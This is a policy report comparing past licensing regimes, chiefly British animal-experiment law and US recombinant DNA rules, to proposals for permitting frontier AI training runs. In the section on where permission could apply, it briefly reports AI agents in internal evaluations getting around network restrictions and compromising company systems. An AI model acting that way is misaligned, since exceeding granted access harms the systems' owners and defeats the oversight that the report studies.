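# Licensing dangerous research: what past regimes imply for permitting frontier AI training runs

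## What is a research license, and what would one cover in AI?

A research license is government permission to do a kind of scientific work that is otherwise forbidden. Britain began requiring licenses for experiments on live animals in 1876. Since then governments have put controls of varying strength on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources), possession of dangerous pathogens, and gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or enhanced ability and can make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible. The question now is whether a company should need permission before it starts a very large training run, the computation that produces or substantially improves an AI model. Congress already has proposals before it. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, November 2026) describes a bill that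 would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to issue credentials for work on "advanced" AI.

No department licenses AI training runs yet, so there is no track record to study. But researchers in some other fields have long needed permission for their work, and their history shows what alarmed legislators into acting, who wrote the rules, and whether accidents became rarer.

Animal research licensing protects the animals, while the rules on recombinant DNA, pathogens and gain-of-function work protect the public from something that might escape the laboratory. A license for AI training would also be meant to protect the public. The British record on animal licensing is therefore good evidence of how licensing bodies behave, but weak evidence of whether a license can prevent a disaster outside the laboratory.

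### Licenses and their relatives

The US Administrative Procedure Act, in the National Archives' text, defines "license" broadly, to include a permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter or "other form of permission". Comparing regimes requires a narrower definition, one that distinguishes a scientist who only has to file a form from one who has to wait for an answer.

| Instrument | What it does | Example |
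|---|---|---|
| License | Gives a person, organization or site standing authorization for a kind of work that the law otherwise forbids | A British scientist's license, under the 1876 act, to experiment on live animals |
| Permit | Authorizes one specific project, experiment or training run | The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's permission to construct a particular reactor |
| Registration | Makes people tell the government who they are and what they are doing, without waiting for approval | The reports that a US executive order of 2023 required on very large training runs |
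| Funding condition | Binds researchers only because they take government money | The National Institutes of Health's rules on recombinant DNA, which bind institutions that take its grants |
| Institutional review | Gives the decision to a committee at the researcher's own institution | A university board that must approve a study on human volunteers |
| Moratorium | Halts a class of work for a time, by agreement or by order | Biologists' voluntary halt to some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 |

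A program's official name does not reliably show whether it is a license or only a registration. The US Federal Select Agent Program requires most people who hold certain dangerous biological agents and toxins to "register". According to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), they must also follow handling rules, carry out security risk assessments and submit to inspections, which in substance is a license. Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, was closer to true registration. It covered training runs above 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic steps), according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Developers had to report these runs but did not have to wait for approval.

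Law professors Biber and Ruhl (2016) give the most careful definition of a permit in *The Permit Power Revisited*. They define it as permission that an agency grants, under a statute and at its own discretion, to do something the statute would otherwise prohibit, with the decision open to court review. By their definition, a permit must have all of these elements, so an informal arrangement in which officials clear some models before release, but no statute forbids releasing a model without clearance, is not a permit.

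Biber and Ruhl also place permits on a spectrum. A general permit, at one end, makes an activity "permitted until prohibited". The agency writes one set of conditions, and anyone who meets them may proceed. A specific permit, at the other end, makes the activity "prohibited until permitted", so each applicant must submit a file and wait for a decision. Notice systems fall in between, with applicants telling the agency and carrying on unless it steps in. *Designing Federal Permitting Programs* (2015), a recommendation from the official body that advises US agencies on procedure, encourages agencies to choose a design that keeps the burden low while maintaining the protection the law requires.

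For AI, a general permit might let any developer train a model of any size if it met published security rules. Under a specific permit, officials would review each planned run. Biber and Ruhl argue that case-by-case review is justified when a single instance of the activity could do a lot of harm or a lot of good. The largest training runs are few and very expensive, so paperwork would probably add little to their cost, not counting any delay. The disagreement over how much harm one run could do is harder to resolve.

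Funding conditions have been a major means of controlling dangerous research in American biology, but they would constrain frontier AI very little because companies pay for the largest runs themselves. Registration, however thorough, leaves the decision with the developer. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as a person's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it, with something to lose by failing to do so. According to the paper, an outsider at most AI laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Registration helps outsiders detect problems, but giving them the power to stop a run requires a license, a permit or a compulsory moratorium.

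### The parts of a licensing regime

Whatever the subject, anyone who wants to understand a licensing regime has to find out seven things about it:

1. What triggers it? It might be a list of organisms, a type of procedure or an amount of computation.
2. What does the license attach to: a person, a site, a project or a material?
3. Who decides? Candidates include a minister, an agency, a panel of scientists and a committee at the applicant's own institution.
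4. By what standard do they decide, and what must the applicant show?
5. Who inspects the work afterwards, how often, and with what right of entry?
6. What happens to people who break the rules or never apply?
7. To whom can a refused applicant appeal, and can anyone appeal against an approval?

Weakness in one part can undo the rest. A strict standard does little if nobody visits the laboratory, and even a well-staffed inspectorate can do little about dangerous work that the trigger misses. The second item matters because a license for an organization depends on whether its people are competent and careful, while a permit for a project depends on whether the work is worth its risk. A regime that assesses only the organization can approve a bad experiment by a good laboratory. Anderljung and colleagues note that an AI license could take either form.

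A license also adds to the penalties a regulator can impose. The Administrative Procedure Act counts suspending or revoking a license as a sanction, alongside fines and seizures. Revocation is a much heavier threat than a fine to a rich company, which can pay the fine and carry on but cannot lawfully do so without its license. Officials may therefore hesitate to revoke one.

### Capture and expert influence

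In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' federal regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, although the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, in which a regulator is steered toward the interests of those it regulates and away from its public purpose.

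Carpenter and Moss (2014), who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think the letter proves less than that. It records an interested lawyer's prediction and isn't direct evidence of what the commission did. They think people diagnose capture far too readily, often only because a company benefited from a rule. In one of their examples, large firms stopped asking for changes to a US workplace standard on cotton dust once they had complied with it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that the firms now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. That may be true, but inertia or broad public support would also explain why a rule stays in place.

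Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for a claim of capture. The person making it must give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. The first requirement is difficult because people disagree about what the public interest is. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking it from the statute, since legislators usually write down what a law is for.

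That gives a test for research as well as for railroads. Did the rule, as written or as applied, shift both toward what the regulated group wanted and away from the stated public purpose? A further question is whether the group pushed for the change.

Suppose biologists persuade an agency to let a class of experiments move to a less secure laboratory. If they have shown that the organism cannot survive outside the laboratory, the public is as safe as before, and the agency has followed sound expert advice. If they showed nothing of the kind and the change mainly saved them money, it was regulatory capture. In a young science, the people who hold the evidence are often those who gain from the conclusion, so an outsider may be unable to tell the two cases apart until somebody without a stake repeats the work.

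Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests have made a regulation worse but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced entirely. Not every advantage to big companies is capture. Biber and Ruhl note that much of the cost of getting a permit is fixed, so it burdens small applicants most, and that a second permit is easier to get than the first. Established AI companies could therefore benefit from a licensing law even if nobody had corrupted it. That is a real drawback of licensing, but it needs a different remedy from capture, such as simpler applications or subsidies for small firms.

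### How a developer makes a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the best model. A frontier model consists mostly of weights, a huge collection of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Before training, these numbers are random and the model can do nothing useful.

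Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pretraining, the model makes predictions about this data, typically the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights when a prediction is wrong. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped write. In post-training, developers make the model useful by training it on selected examples and rewarding it for good answers, such as a correct proof or a program that runs. They alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Some of the tests are dangerous capability experiments, which deliberately draw out or build an ability that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks.

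Next the developer connects the model to other software, such as a chat interface, filters or tools that let it act on a computer. The developer's own staff may use the model for some time before anyone else does, and outsiders usually know little about this use. Release can mean selling access to a model that stays on the developer's machines, or publishing the weights for anyone to download, a step nobody can reverse. Training often continues after release, so a model with the same name can become more capable over time.

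This computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. A floating-point number is the computer's version of scientific notation, a whole number scaled by a power of a fixed base. The EU's AI Act counts any mathematical operation or assignment involving such numbers, so adding two of them is one FLOP. The unit measures total work, not speed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need roughly 16,000 years to perform that many.

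### Where permission could apply

A law could require permission at almost any stage of AI development. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024), a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, identifies three stages for licensing, which are assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a license for a data center, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) divides deployment into publishing the weights and selling access, with separate permission for each. Internal use and dangerous capability experiments could also require their own permission.

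Requiring permission at release is attractive because the regulator has a finished model to test, much as a drug regulator has trial results to read. Before training, the regulator has only a plan. Anderljung and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so an official deciding on a training permit would have to judge the developer's precautions, such as its security against theft and its plans for testing during training, more than the model. Nuclear regulators handle a similar problem by requiring one authorization to construct a reactor and another to operate it, as Mark and Scher describe.

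The argument for acting before a model's release is that it can cause harm before then. Thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, and Anderljung and colleagues add that a company might never intend to offer its model widely, instead using it to develop intellectual property that it distributes by other means. Between May and July 2026, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A permit required only for release would not have covered this internal work.

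A permit for only the one big training run would also have gaps. Epoch AI found that at three AI companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs took a minority of the computing budget for research and development. Three companies is a small sample, but the finding suggests that much experimentation happens outside the run a regulator would think to examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that reward-based post-training and the computation a model uses while answering have both become more important relative to pretraining.

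Definitions can also create gaps in coverage. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. An American licensing law that copied this exclusion could miss internal use and the experiments that come before it.

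## Why did Britain license animal experiments, and who controlled the licenses?

Britain's Cruelty to Animals Act of 1876 was the first law anywhere to regulate scientific experiments on live animals, according to *On the Cruelty to Animals Act, 15 August 1876* (Hamilton, 2013). The campaign for the law began in response to a textbook and one ugly public demonstration, rather than an accident. Very few people in Britain were experimenting on live animals at the time.

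In the early 1870s, British scientists were importing experimental physiology from France and Germany. This often meant operating on live animals, which Victorians called vivisection. In 1873 John Burdon Sanderson, a leading physiologist, and three colleagues published the *Handbook for the Physiological Laboratory*. Its introduction described it as a book for beginners, but it gave no instructions about anesthetics. Burdon Sanderson thought the country had only about fifteen experimental physiologists, but opponents took the book as a plan to train many more. He later explained that physiologists used anesthetics whenever they could and that he had taken this for granted. In 1871 the British Association for the Advancement of Science had discussed a draft code that called for anesthetics whenever possible and reserved painful research for skilled people with proper laboratories. Hamilton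 points out that the *Handbook* doesn't mention this code.

In August 1874 the French physiologist Eugene Magnan injected dogs with alcohol and absinthe at a British Medical Association meeting in Norwich, to show that they caused epileptic fits. Doctors in the audience protested, and the president of the Royal College of Surgeons in Ireland cut one dog's restraints and called the magistrates. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA) then prosecuted Magnan and three English colleagues who had arranged the event, using an 1822 law against cruelty to cattle and other large domestic animals. The court did not convict the three Englishmen, because they had organized the demonstration without taking part in it. The case showed that the 1822 law could do little about experiments.

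A month after the trial, the writer Frances Power Cobbe asked the RSPCA to organize against vivisection. More than 600 people backed her request, including Tennyson and Robert Browning. The society's response disappointed her, and she went on to lead her own movement.

### What Darwin and his friends wanted

*Darwin's Compromise* (Boddice 2021) describes how Charles Darwin came to support regulation. In January 1875 Darwin wrote to the biologist Thomas Huxley that Parliament might pass a stringent law and stop the revival of physiology in Britain. He was also troubled to have heard that experimenters sometimes skipped anesthetics they could have used and repeated experiments needlessly. He suggested that biologists ask for a reasonable law before somebody else obtained an unreasonable one. Huxley agreed that this was right and also the best way of "taking the wind out of the enemy's sails".

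Two bills reached Parliament in May 1875, eight days apart. Cobbe was behind the first, known as Henniker's bill. It confined vivisection to registered premises and let the Home Secretary, the minister for domestic affairs, order inspections of them. It also required anesthetics in every experiment unless the experimenter held a personal license, and it set fines of up to £20.

Darwin's son-in-law drafted the second bill, and Lyon Playfair, a chemist and member of Parliament, introduced it. It had heavier penalties than the first, up to £50 and three months in prison, but it covered much less. Scientists could perform painless experiments for the sake of discovery without a license, and an experiment under anesthetic counted as painless. Painful experiments needed a license, which would last five years. The scientist would judge whether an experiment was painful, and so whether to apply for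 a license.

The scientists soon lost control of their own bill. Playfair amended it, and Huxley noticed that the new version might ban demonstrations to students. Burdon Sanderson withdrew his support and said he was delighted that compromise was over. The government appointed a Royal Commission, which included Huxley, and both bills lapsed.

The commission heard 53 witnesses between July and December 1875. Eminent doctors testified that the experiments had medical value and that the experimenters cared about suffering. Then Emanuel Klein, who co-wrote the *Handbook*, told the commissioners that he anesthetized animals only to protect himself from scratches. The historian Richard French, whose work Hamilton draws on, believes the commission would not have recommended any regulation without Klein's testimony.

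The government's bill of May 1876 went further than the commission had recommended. It allowed only experiments with a medical use and banned experiments on dogs and cats. Doctors lobbied against it all summer and won large changes, though they did not get Playfair's exemption for work under anesthetic. Anyone experimenting on live vertebrates would need a license.

### The 1876 act

UK Parliament's *Cruelty to Animals Act* bans experiments "calculated to give pain" on living vertebrates except under its restrictions. The experimenter must hold a license from the Secretary of State, in practice the Home Secretary. The experiment must aim at new physiological knowledge, or at knowledge useful for saving life or relieving suffering. Accepting physiological knowledge alone made the act much broader than the government's first bill, which required a medical use. The experimenter must keep the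 animal under anesthetic throughout, and must kill it before it wakes if it is seriously injured or likely to be in pain. Curare, which paralyzes an animal without dulling pain, does not count as an anesthetic. The act also forbids performing experiments to practice manual skill and showing painful experiments to the general public.

Scientists could get around several of these rules with a certificate, and there was a different ground for each exception.

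| What the scientist wanted to do | What the certificate had to state |
|---|---|
| Use an anesthetized animal in a lecture | The students could not learn properly without it |
| Use no anesthetic | An anesthetic would defeat the purpose of the experiment |
| Let the animal wake up afterwards | Killing it first would defeat the purpose |
| Repeat an earlier experiment to test its result | Knowledge could not advance without the test |
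| Use a dog or cat without anesthetic | Only an animal of that kind would do, and no other was available |
| Use a horse, donkey or mule at all | Only that animal would do, and no other was available |

The scientific establishment took part in this procedure from the start. An application for a license needed the signature of the president of a leading scientific or medical body, such as the Royal Society or a royal college. It also needed a professor's signature, unless the applicant already held a suitable chair. The same people signed the certificates. The applicant sent a copy of the certificate to the Home Secretary and could begin using it a week later, although the Home Secretary could disallow or suspend it at any time. In Biber and Ruhl's terms, the license was a specific permission, and the certificate came closer to a notice system. Officials did not have to make a decision on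 the certificate, even though it was the document that allowed pain.

The Home Secretary could require a laboratory to be registered as a condition of any license, and places used for teaching had to register. Inspectors had to visit registered places "from time to time", but the act set no frequency. A first offense carried a fine of up to £50, and a later one up to £100 or three months in prison. People convicted under the act could appeal, but the act gave no appeal to scientists whose applications the Home Secretary refused. Nobody could prosecute a license holder under the act without the Home Secretary's written consent.

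Both supporters and opponents of animal experiments complained about the act. Physiologists formed the Physiological Society in 1876 to defend their interests, and a year later it found that the Home Office was suspending and refusing certificates. John Simon, formerly the country's first chief medical officer, protested in 1881 that the act had replaced the investigator's conscience with the scrutiny of a politician who had no scientific training. Darwin wrote to *The Times* that year that the act was very different from the bill he had envisioned.

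Opponents of vivisection called the act the "Vivisector's Charter", and the clause on prosecution gave them good reason. Anyone who wanted to prosecute a licensed scientist under the act needed the consent of the minister who had approved his license. The RSPCA warned its readers that the police could hardly apply such a complicated act, and that private people would find it even harder.

Both complaints were partly justified, though mostly at different times. In the first few years the Home Office delayed research. The Physiological Society won some relief through informal pressure in early 1878, and after 1882 researchers had much less to complain about, for reasons they did not make public.

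### The Ferrier trial and the scientists' association

At the International Medical Congress in London in August 1881, the Scottish neurologist David Ferrier argued that particular areas of the brain control particular functions, and the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz disagreed. Delegates went to Gerald Yeo's laboratory at King's College to examine two macaques from which Yeo had removed parts of the brain, and the animals' disabilities supported Ferrier's view.

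Cobbe's organization, the Victoria Street Society, compared press accounts of the debate with the Home Office's license records and concluded that Ferrier lacked the right licenses. It prosecuted him that November. The case failed in court because Yeo had done the operations, and he held a license that let him keep the monkeys alive. Ferrier was the first well-known scientist prosecuted under the act, though Gustav Adolph Arbrath had faced a charge in 1876 over advertising a public demonstration.

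Ferrier's colleagues were alarmed even though he had won his case. They had been collecting money for him, and the physician Samuel Wilks proposed spending it on a body to defend researchers in general. This body, the Association for the Advancement of Medicine by Research (AAMR), first met in April 1882. Darwin, who died the day before the meeting, had declined to lead it but had promised £100.

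The association's founding memorandum argued that the investigator must ultimately decide how to get a result with the least suffering. At its first executive meeting, in May, the association set up a sub-committee, which identified government licensing as the practical obstacle to research and proposed that the association review applications itself. The Home Secretary went further and offered to consider only applications that its council had recommended. By January 1883 the two sides had settled the details of the arrangement, which neither announced, and the Home Office was sending applications to the association's secretary, Philip Pye-Smith, at his private address.

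Boddice used the association's own minutes to reconstruct how it handled applications. When an application looked doubtful, the association held it until the applicant revised it, so the Home Office rarely saw one it might refuse. Members did not have to recuse themselves from applications they were involved in. In 1883 the executive committee recommended a license for the researcher Heneage Gibbes after two of its own members, Burdon Sanderson and the physician William Jenner, had signed his application.

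In 1886 a government inspector examined a proposal for experiments on dogs. He saw no reason to think the experiments would advance knowledge, and he expected them to cause more suffering than their usefulness could justify. The Home Office asked the association for "further observations". The association sent a long letter supporting the proposal, and within a week the Home Secretary granted the license and a certificate.

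### Capture, or expert advice?

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture starts from the public interest. The act's preamble says that it extends the law against animal cruelty to laboratories, so its public purpose was to spare animals pain that research did not need. The association's minutes are good evidence of intent, since they record in 1882 that it wanted to remove the obstacles licensing created. The dog case of 1886 is evidence that policy shifted, because the one official asked to judge the experiments on the public's behalf said no and the researchers' representatives overruled him.

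The Home Secretary had to ask somebody for advice, because neither he nor his clerks could tell whether an experiment on the brain would still work under anesthetic. Playfair had warned Darwin in 1875 that nobody could explain the likely benefit of a particular experiment to "the unscientific". The act itself gave the presidents of the scientific bodies a role in the procedure. The inspector may also have been wrong about the dogs.

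The association did not always get its way. In 1884, despite heavy pressure from the association, the Home Office refused applications from Yeo and another researcher to experiment on cats or dogs without anesthetic, the kind of work the public minded most.

Ministers consulted physiologists because they knew little physiology, but that doesn't explain why they relied on a group that existed to promote experiments, let its members judge applications they had signed, and kept the arrangement quiet. The charge of capture holds up well on those points. Boddice calls the act "a dead letter" after 1882, which seems too strong. Scientists still needed licenses and certificates, public shows were still illegal, and ministers could still refuse applications. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, this looks more like weak capture than strong. How much it harmed the animals is harder to say, because that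 depends on whether the association's revisions reduced pain or only improved the paperwork.

### How the association lost its role

Campaigners attacked the arrangement for decades but failed to end it. In 1903 Louisa Lind-af-Hageby and Liese Schartau, who had trained in medicine in London so that they could argue with scientists about the science, published *The Shambles of Science*. It described a brown terrier that physiologists at University College had used in repeated experiments. The book renewed public anger, and three years later the government appointed a second inquiry, the Royal Commission on Vivisection (1912). The commission finished hearing witnesses in 1908 but took four more years to report, partly because two of its ten members died. All eight surviving members signed the final report in March 1912, three of them with reservations, according to The Spectator (1912).

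The commission recommended an expert body to advise the Home Secretary, and this body took over the association's role. *UK animal research regulation*, a guide by Understanding Animal Research, a group that supports such research, dates the new body to 1912, while Hamilton has the association's role lasting until 1913. The change needed no new statute because no statute had given the association its power. Hamilton thinks little else changed, and that the commission made an existing alliance official. But a campaigning society no longer vetted the applications.

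### Three licenses instead of one

The 1876 law lasted 110 years, until Parliament replaced it with the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, partly to carry out a European directive. Parliament amended the new act in 2012 to match a stricter directive. The Home Office's *Animals in Science Regulation Unit annual report 2024* describes the three kinds of license researchers now need.

A personal license lets someone carry out particular procedures on particular kinds of animal, and the holder must be supervised until competent. An establishment license covers the place, which must have suitable housing and a named person who is responsible for compliance. A project license authorizes one program of work and the procedures in it. In this report's terms, the project license is a permit. It had no real equivalent under the 1876 act, when officials licensed a person and certificates relaxed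 the rules for that person's experiments.

The test changed too. Under the 1876 act, officials considered whether an experiment had a proper purpose and whether the pain was necessary to it, so a painful experiment could pass even if its result was trivial. Since 1986 they have had to weigh the likely harm to the animals against the project's likely benefit, and they must refuse if a satisfactory method without animals exists. The inspector in the dog case had made much the same comparison a century earlier, though the law did not require it.

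Inspectors in the Home Office's Animals in Science Regulation Unit, who are civil servants, now weigh each application, normally within 40 working days, or 55 for a complex one. An independent committee of experts, the successor to the 1912 body, advises on the hardest cases, such as severe procedures on dogs or primates. It must consider the needs of science as well as the protection of animals. Since 1999 each institution has also had its own ethical review body.

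Researchers still have some of their old protection from prosecution. Nobody can bring a prosecution under the 1986 act without the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions (*Cruelty Free International v Information Commissioner and Home Office*, Upper Tribunal, 2026). This still restricts private cases like Ferrier's, but a prosecutor now decides whether they can go ahead, rather than the minister who grants the licenses.

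### The system in 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024 the unit regulated 134 establishments, 2,315 active projects and 13,311 holders of personal licenses. It had about twelve full-time inspectors, eight handling applications and four handling compliance. License fees fund most of the work. In 2021 the unit separated licensing from compliance and stopped assigning inspectors to particular establishments. The unit presented these changes as modern regulatory practice, but they should also make it harder for an inspector to grow close to one laboratory.

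Only ten of the unit's 68 audits in 2024 were unannounced, though Understanding Animal Research describes inspections as "often unannounced". Establishments reported 69% of the breaches the unit confirmed that year, and audits found 3%. The Home Office treats self-reporting as a sign of a healthy culture, but critics say the regulator depends on the people it regulates. The petition *Launch a public inquiry into the regulation of animal experimentation* (Egan, 2026) makes that complaint and adds that breaches of the act have led to no fines or prosecutions in ten years. It passed 10,000 signatures in September 2026, which obliges the government to respond.

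A recent dispute is about secrecy. From 1998 the Home Office in practice refused to license tests of cosmetic ingredients on animals. It began granting these licenses again in 2019 without saying so publicly, according to *Upper Tribunal says secrecy around UK animal experiments is unlawful* (Gibson, 2026). Parliament had not changed the harm-benefit test. In 2023 Cruelty Free International, the campaign group that published Gibson's article, asked to see how officials had applied the test, and the Home Office withheld much of the material. Under section 24 of the 1986 act, officials can be imprisoned for up to two years for disclosing what applicants tell them in confidence.

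In August 2026 the Upper Tribunal held that the refusal violated the group's right to receive information under the European Convention on Human Rights. It still dismissed the request, because it could not interpret section 24 in a way that fitted the convention and had no power to declare the two incompatible. The headline on Gibson's article makes the group's victory sound larger than it was. The group now expects the case to go to the Court of Appeal.

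Its science director told Gibson that licensing should not be "a cosy club between researchers and regulators". Cobbe's allies made much the same complaint about the association in the 1880s, and its minutes have since shown that they were largely right. No comparable evidence exists against today's inspectors, but outsiders cannot check how inspectors weigh harm against benefit while section 24 stands. The government said in 2014 that the section was incompatible with its policy on openness, and in June 2026 it told Parliament the section was still under review.

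## How did biologists come to write the rules for recombinant DNA?

In Victorian Britain, campaigners demanded rules for research and physiologists tried to soften them. A century later, American molecular biologists warned about the risks of their own experiments, voluntarily halted some of them, and wrote safety rules before any legislature acted. Congress considered a licensing law but never passed one.

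A biologist makes recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from two sources and joining a piece of one to a vector, a carrier such as a virus's DNA or a plasmid (a small ring of DNA found in bacteria). The vector takes the new gene into a host cell, often the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which copies the gene whenever it divides.

### Berg's experiment and the moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join DNA from a bacterial virus to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. He also planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and Robert Pollack, one of the instructors, telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and SV40 could make human cells in culture look like tumor cells. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed putting the hybrid into *E. coli*, as Fredrickson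 (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Donald Fredrickson wrote as an insider, having directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, through most of the controversy.

Within two years the technique had become much easier. Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had isolated an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends on cut DNA, which lets pieces from different sources join. At the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in June 1973, Boyer reported that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had combined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. Two listeners asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour of discussion, the remaining participants voted to send the National Academy of Sciences a letter asking it to study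 the problem, and to publish the letter.

The academy put Berg in charge. He and a few colleagues met for one day in April 1974, and in July they called for a voluntary worldwide moratorium on two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. The group also asked NIH to appoint a committee to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting. Nobody could enforce the moratorium, but Cook-Deegan wrote in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a federal bioethics commission, that he knew of no violations.

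### Who was at Asilomar, and what they discussed

The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center on the California coast. Berg settled the invitation list. According to Fredrickson, about 90 of those invited were American and another 60 came from 12 other countries, nearly all of them leading molecular biologists. A few worked for companies, including Merck and General Electric. A handful of lawyers spoke, and sixteen journalists came on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended.

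No organization had a representative at the conference, so laboratory workers' unions and environmental groups had no voice. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, regretted the absence of ecologists. Science for the People, a watchdog group that included molecular biologists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely alone and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a part in the decision. Participants received copies of the letter but never formally discussed it.

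David Baltimore, one of the organizers, opened by saying that the participants had to decide which experiments should go ahead and with what precautions. The organizers wanted participants to discuss hazards more than benefits, and in practice they discussed accidents, such as a laboratory worker swallowing altered bacteria or a tumor virus spreading in a new host. Fredrickson's day-by-day account mentions no session on biological weapons or on altering human genes.

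The experts' knowledge was incomplete even on accidents. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infections, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. They admitted they had too little experience. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, made the most useful proposal of the week, which was that scientists cripple the bacteria and vectors themselves so that anything that escaped the laboratory would die. People called this biological containment, to distinguish it from physical barriers.

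On the third evening the lawyers explained legal liability and warned the scientists that government would insist on a say. One suggested that the secretary of labor might have final authority over the rules. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined "to close ranks" and show that they could finish what they had begun. The organizers worked through the night on a statement that let most research resume under containment. At noon the next day the participants approved it on a show of hands, with four or five against. The dissenters included James Watson, who had signed the call for the moratorium, and Cohen, who protested that he had not seen the final wording.

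### How the NIH Guidelines worked

NIH's new committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules almost immediately, and full guidelines followed in June 1976. According to Singer's *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977), the committee set containment high at first because the hazards were conjectural, and planned to lower it as evidence came in. The guidelines banned some experiments, such as putting the gene for botulinum toxin into bacteria or deliberately releasing altered organisms outdoors.

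Every permitted experiment needed a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological one. For *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, the biological levels ran from EK1 to EK3. The survival figure for EK2 comes from the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice for handling microbes |
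| P2 | Extra precautions, such as avoiding airborne droplets |
| P3 | A laboratory at lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air leaks in and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, as for the deadliest known pathogens |
| EK1 | Ordinary K-12, which seldom settles in the human gut, with a suitable vector |
| EK2 | A weakened host or vector, so that about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
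| EK3 | An EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals |

The scientist first checked the list of banned experiments and then looked up the source of the foreign DNA. Containment grew stricter as the source got closer to humans, because primate DNA was likelier to carry viruses that infect people or genes that would work in them. These were the requirements for "shotgun" experiments, in which the scientist chops up all of an organism's DNA and inserts the fragments without knowing what each contains:

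| Source of the DNA | Containment |
|---|---|
| Adult primates, including humans | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals, and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates that make no potent toxin | P2 with EK2 |
| Harmless plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

A biologist who wanted to isolate one chicken gene through a shotgun experiment would need P3 and EK2, meaning a low-pressure laboratory and a weakened bacterium that the NIH director had certified. If she first purified the DNA fragment until it made up 99% of her sample, and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes, she could drop to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once she had a fully characterized colony of bacteria carrying the gene, again with evidence that it was harmless, P2 and EK1 were enough. For the same shotgun experiment with adult human DNA,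 she would have needed one of the few P4 laboratories, because nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for certification.

The biologist first assessed the hazard herself and put her assessment in her grant application. A biohazard committee at her university certified the facilities. NIH's scientific reviewers then checked her assessment while judging the science, and could refer disagreements to NIH's recombinant DNA office or its advisory committee.

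### Why this was not a license

The Guidelines were a condition of funding, and other federal agencies soon applied them to their own grantees. No statute forbade the work, so companies spending their own money could lawfully ignore the rules. In *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, Johnson (1982) reported that most companies had chosen to comply.

A funding condition can still penalize the researchers it covers. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without authorization. NIH found that he had violated both its Guidelines and the rules protecting human subjects. He resigned as chair of his department and lost several grants before they were due to end, and for three years he had to attach the investigators' report to certain new grant applications. NIH had this leverage because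 the federal government funded most recombinant DNA research in the 1970s.

### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) drafted the Guidelines, advised on changes, and recommended which weakened bacteria and vectors to certify. In July 1976 it had 14 members. Thirteen were scientists or physicians, and the other taught public affairs at the University of Texas. Eight of the 14 had attended Asilomar.

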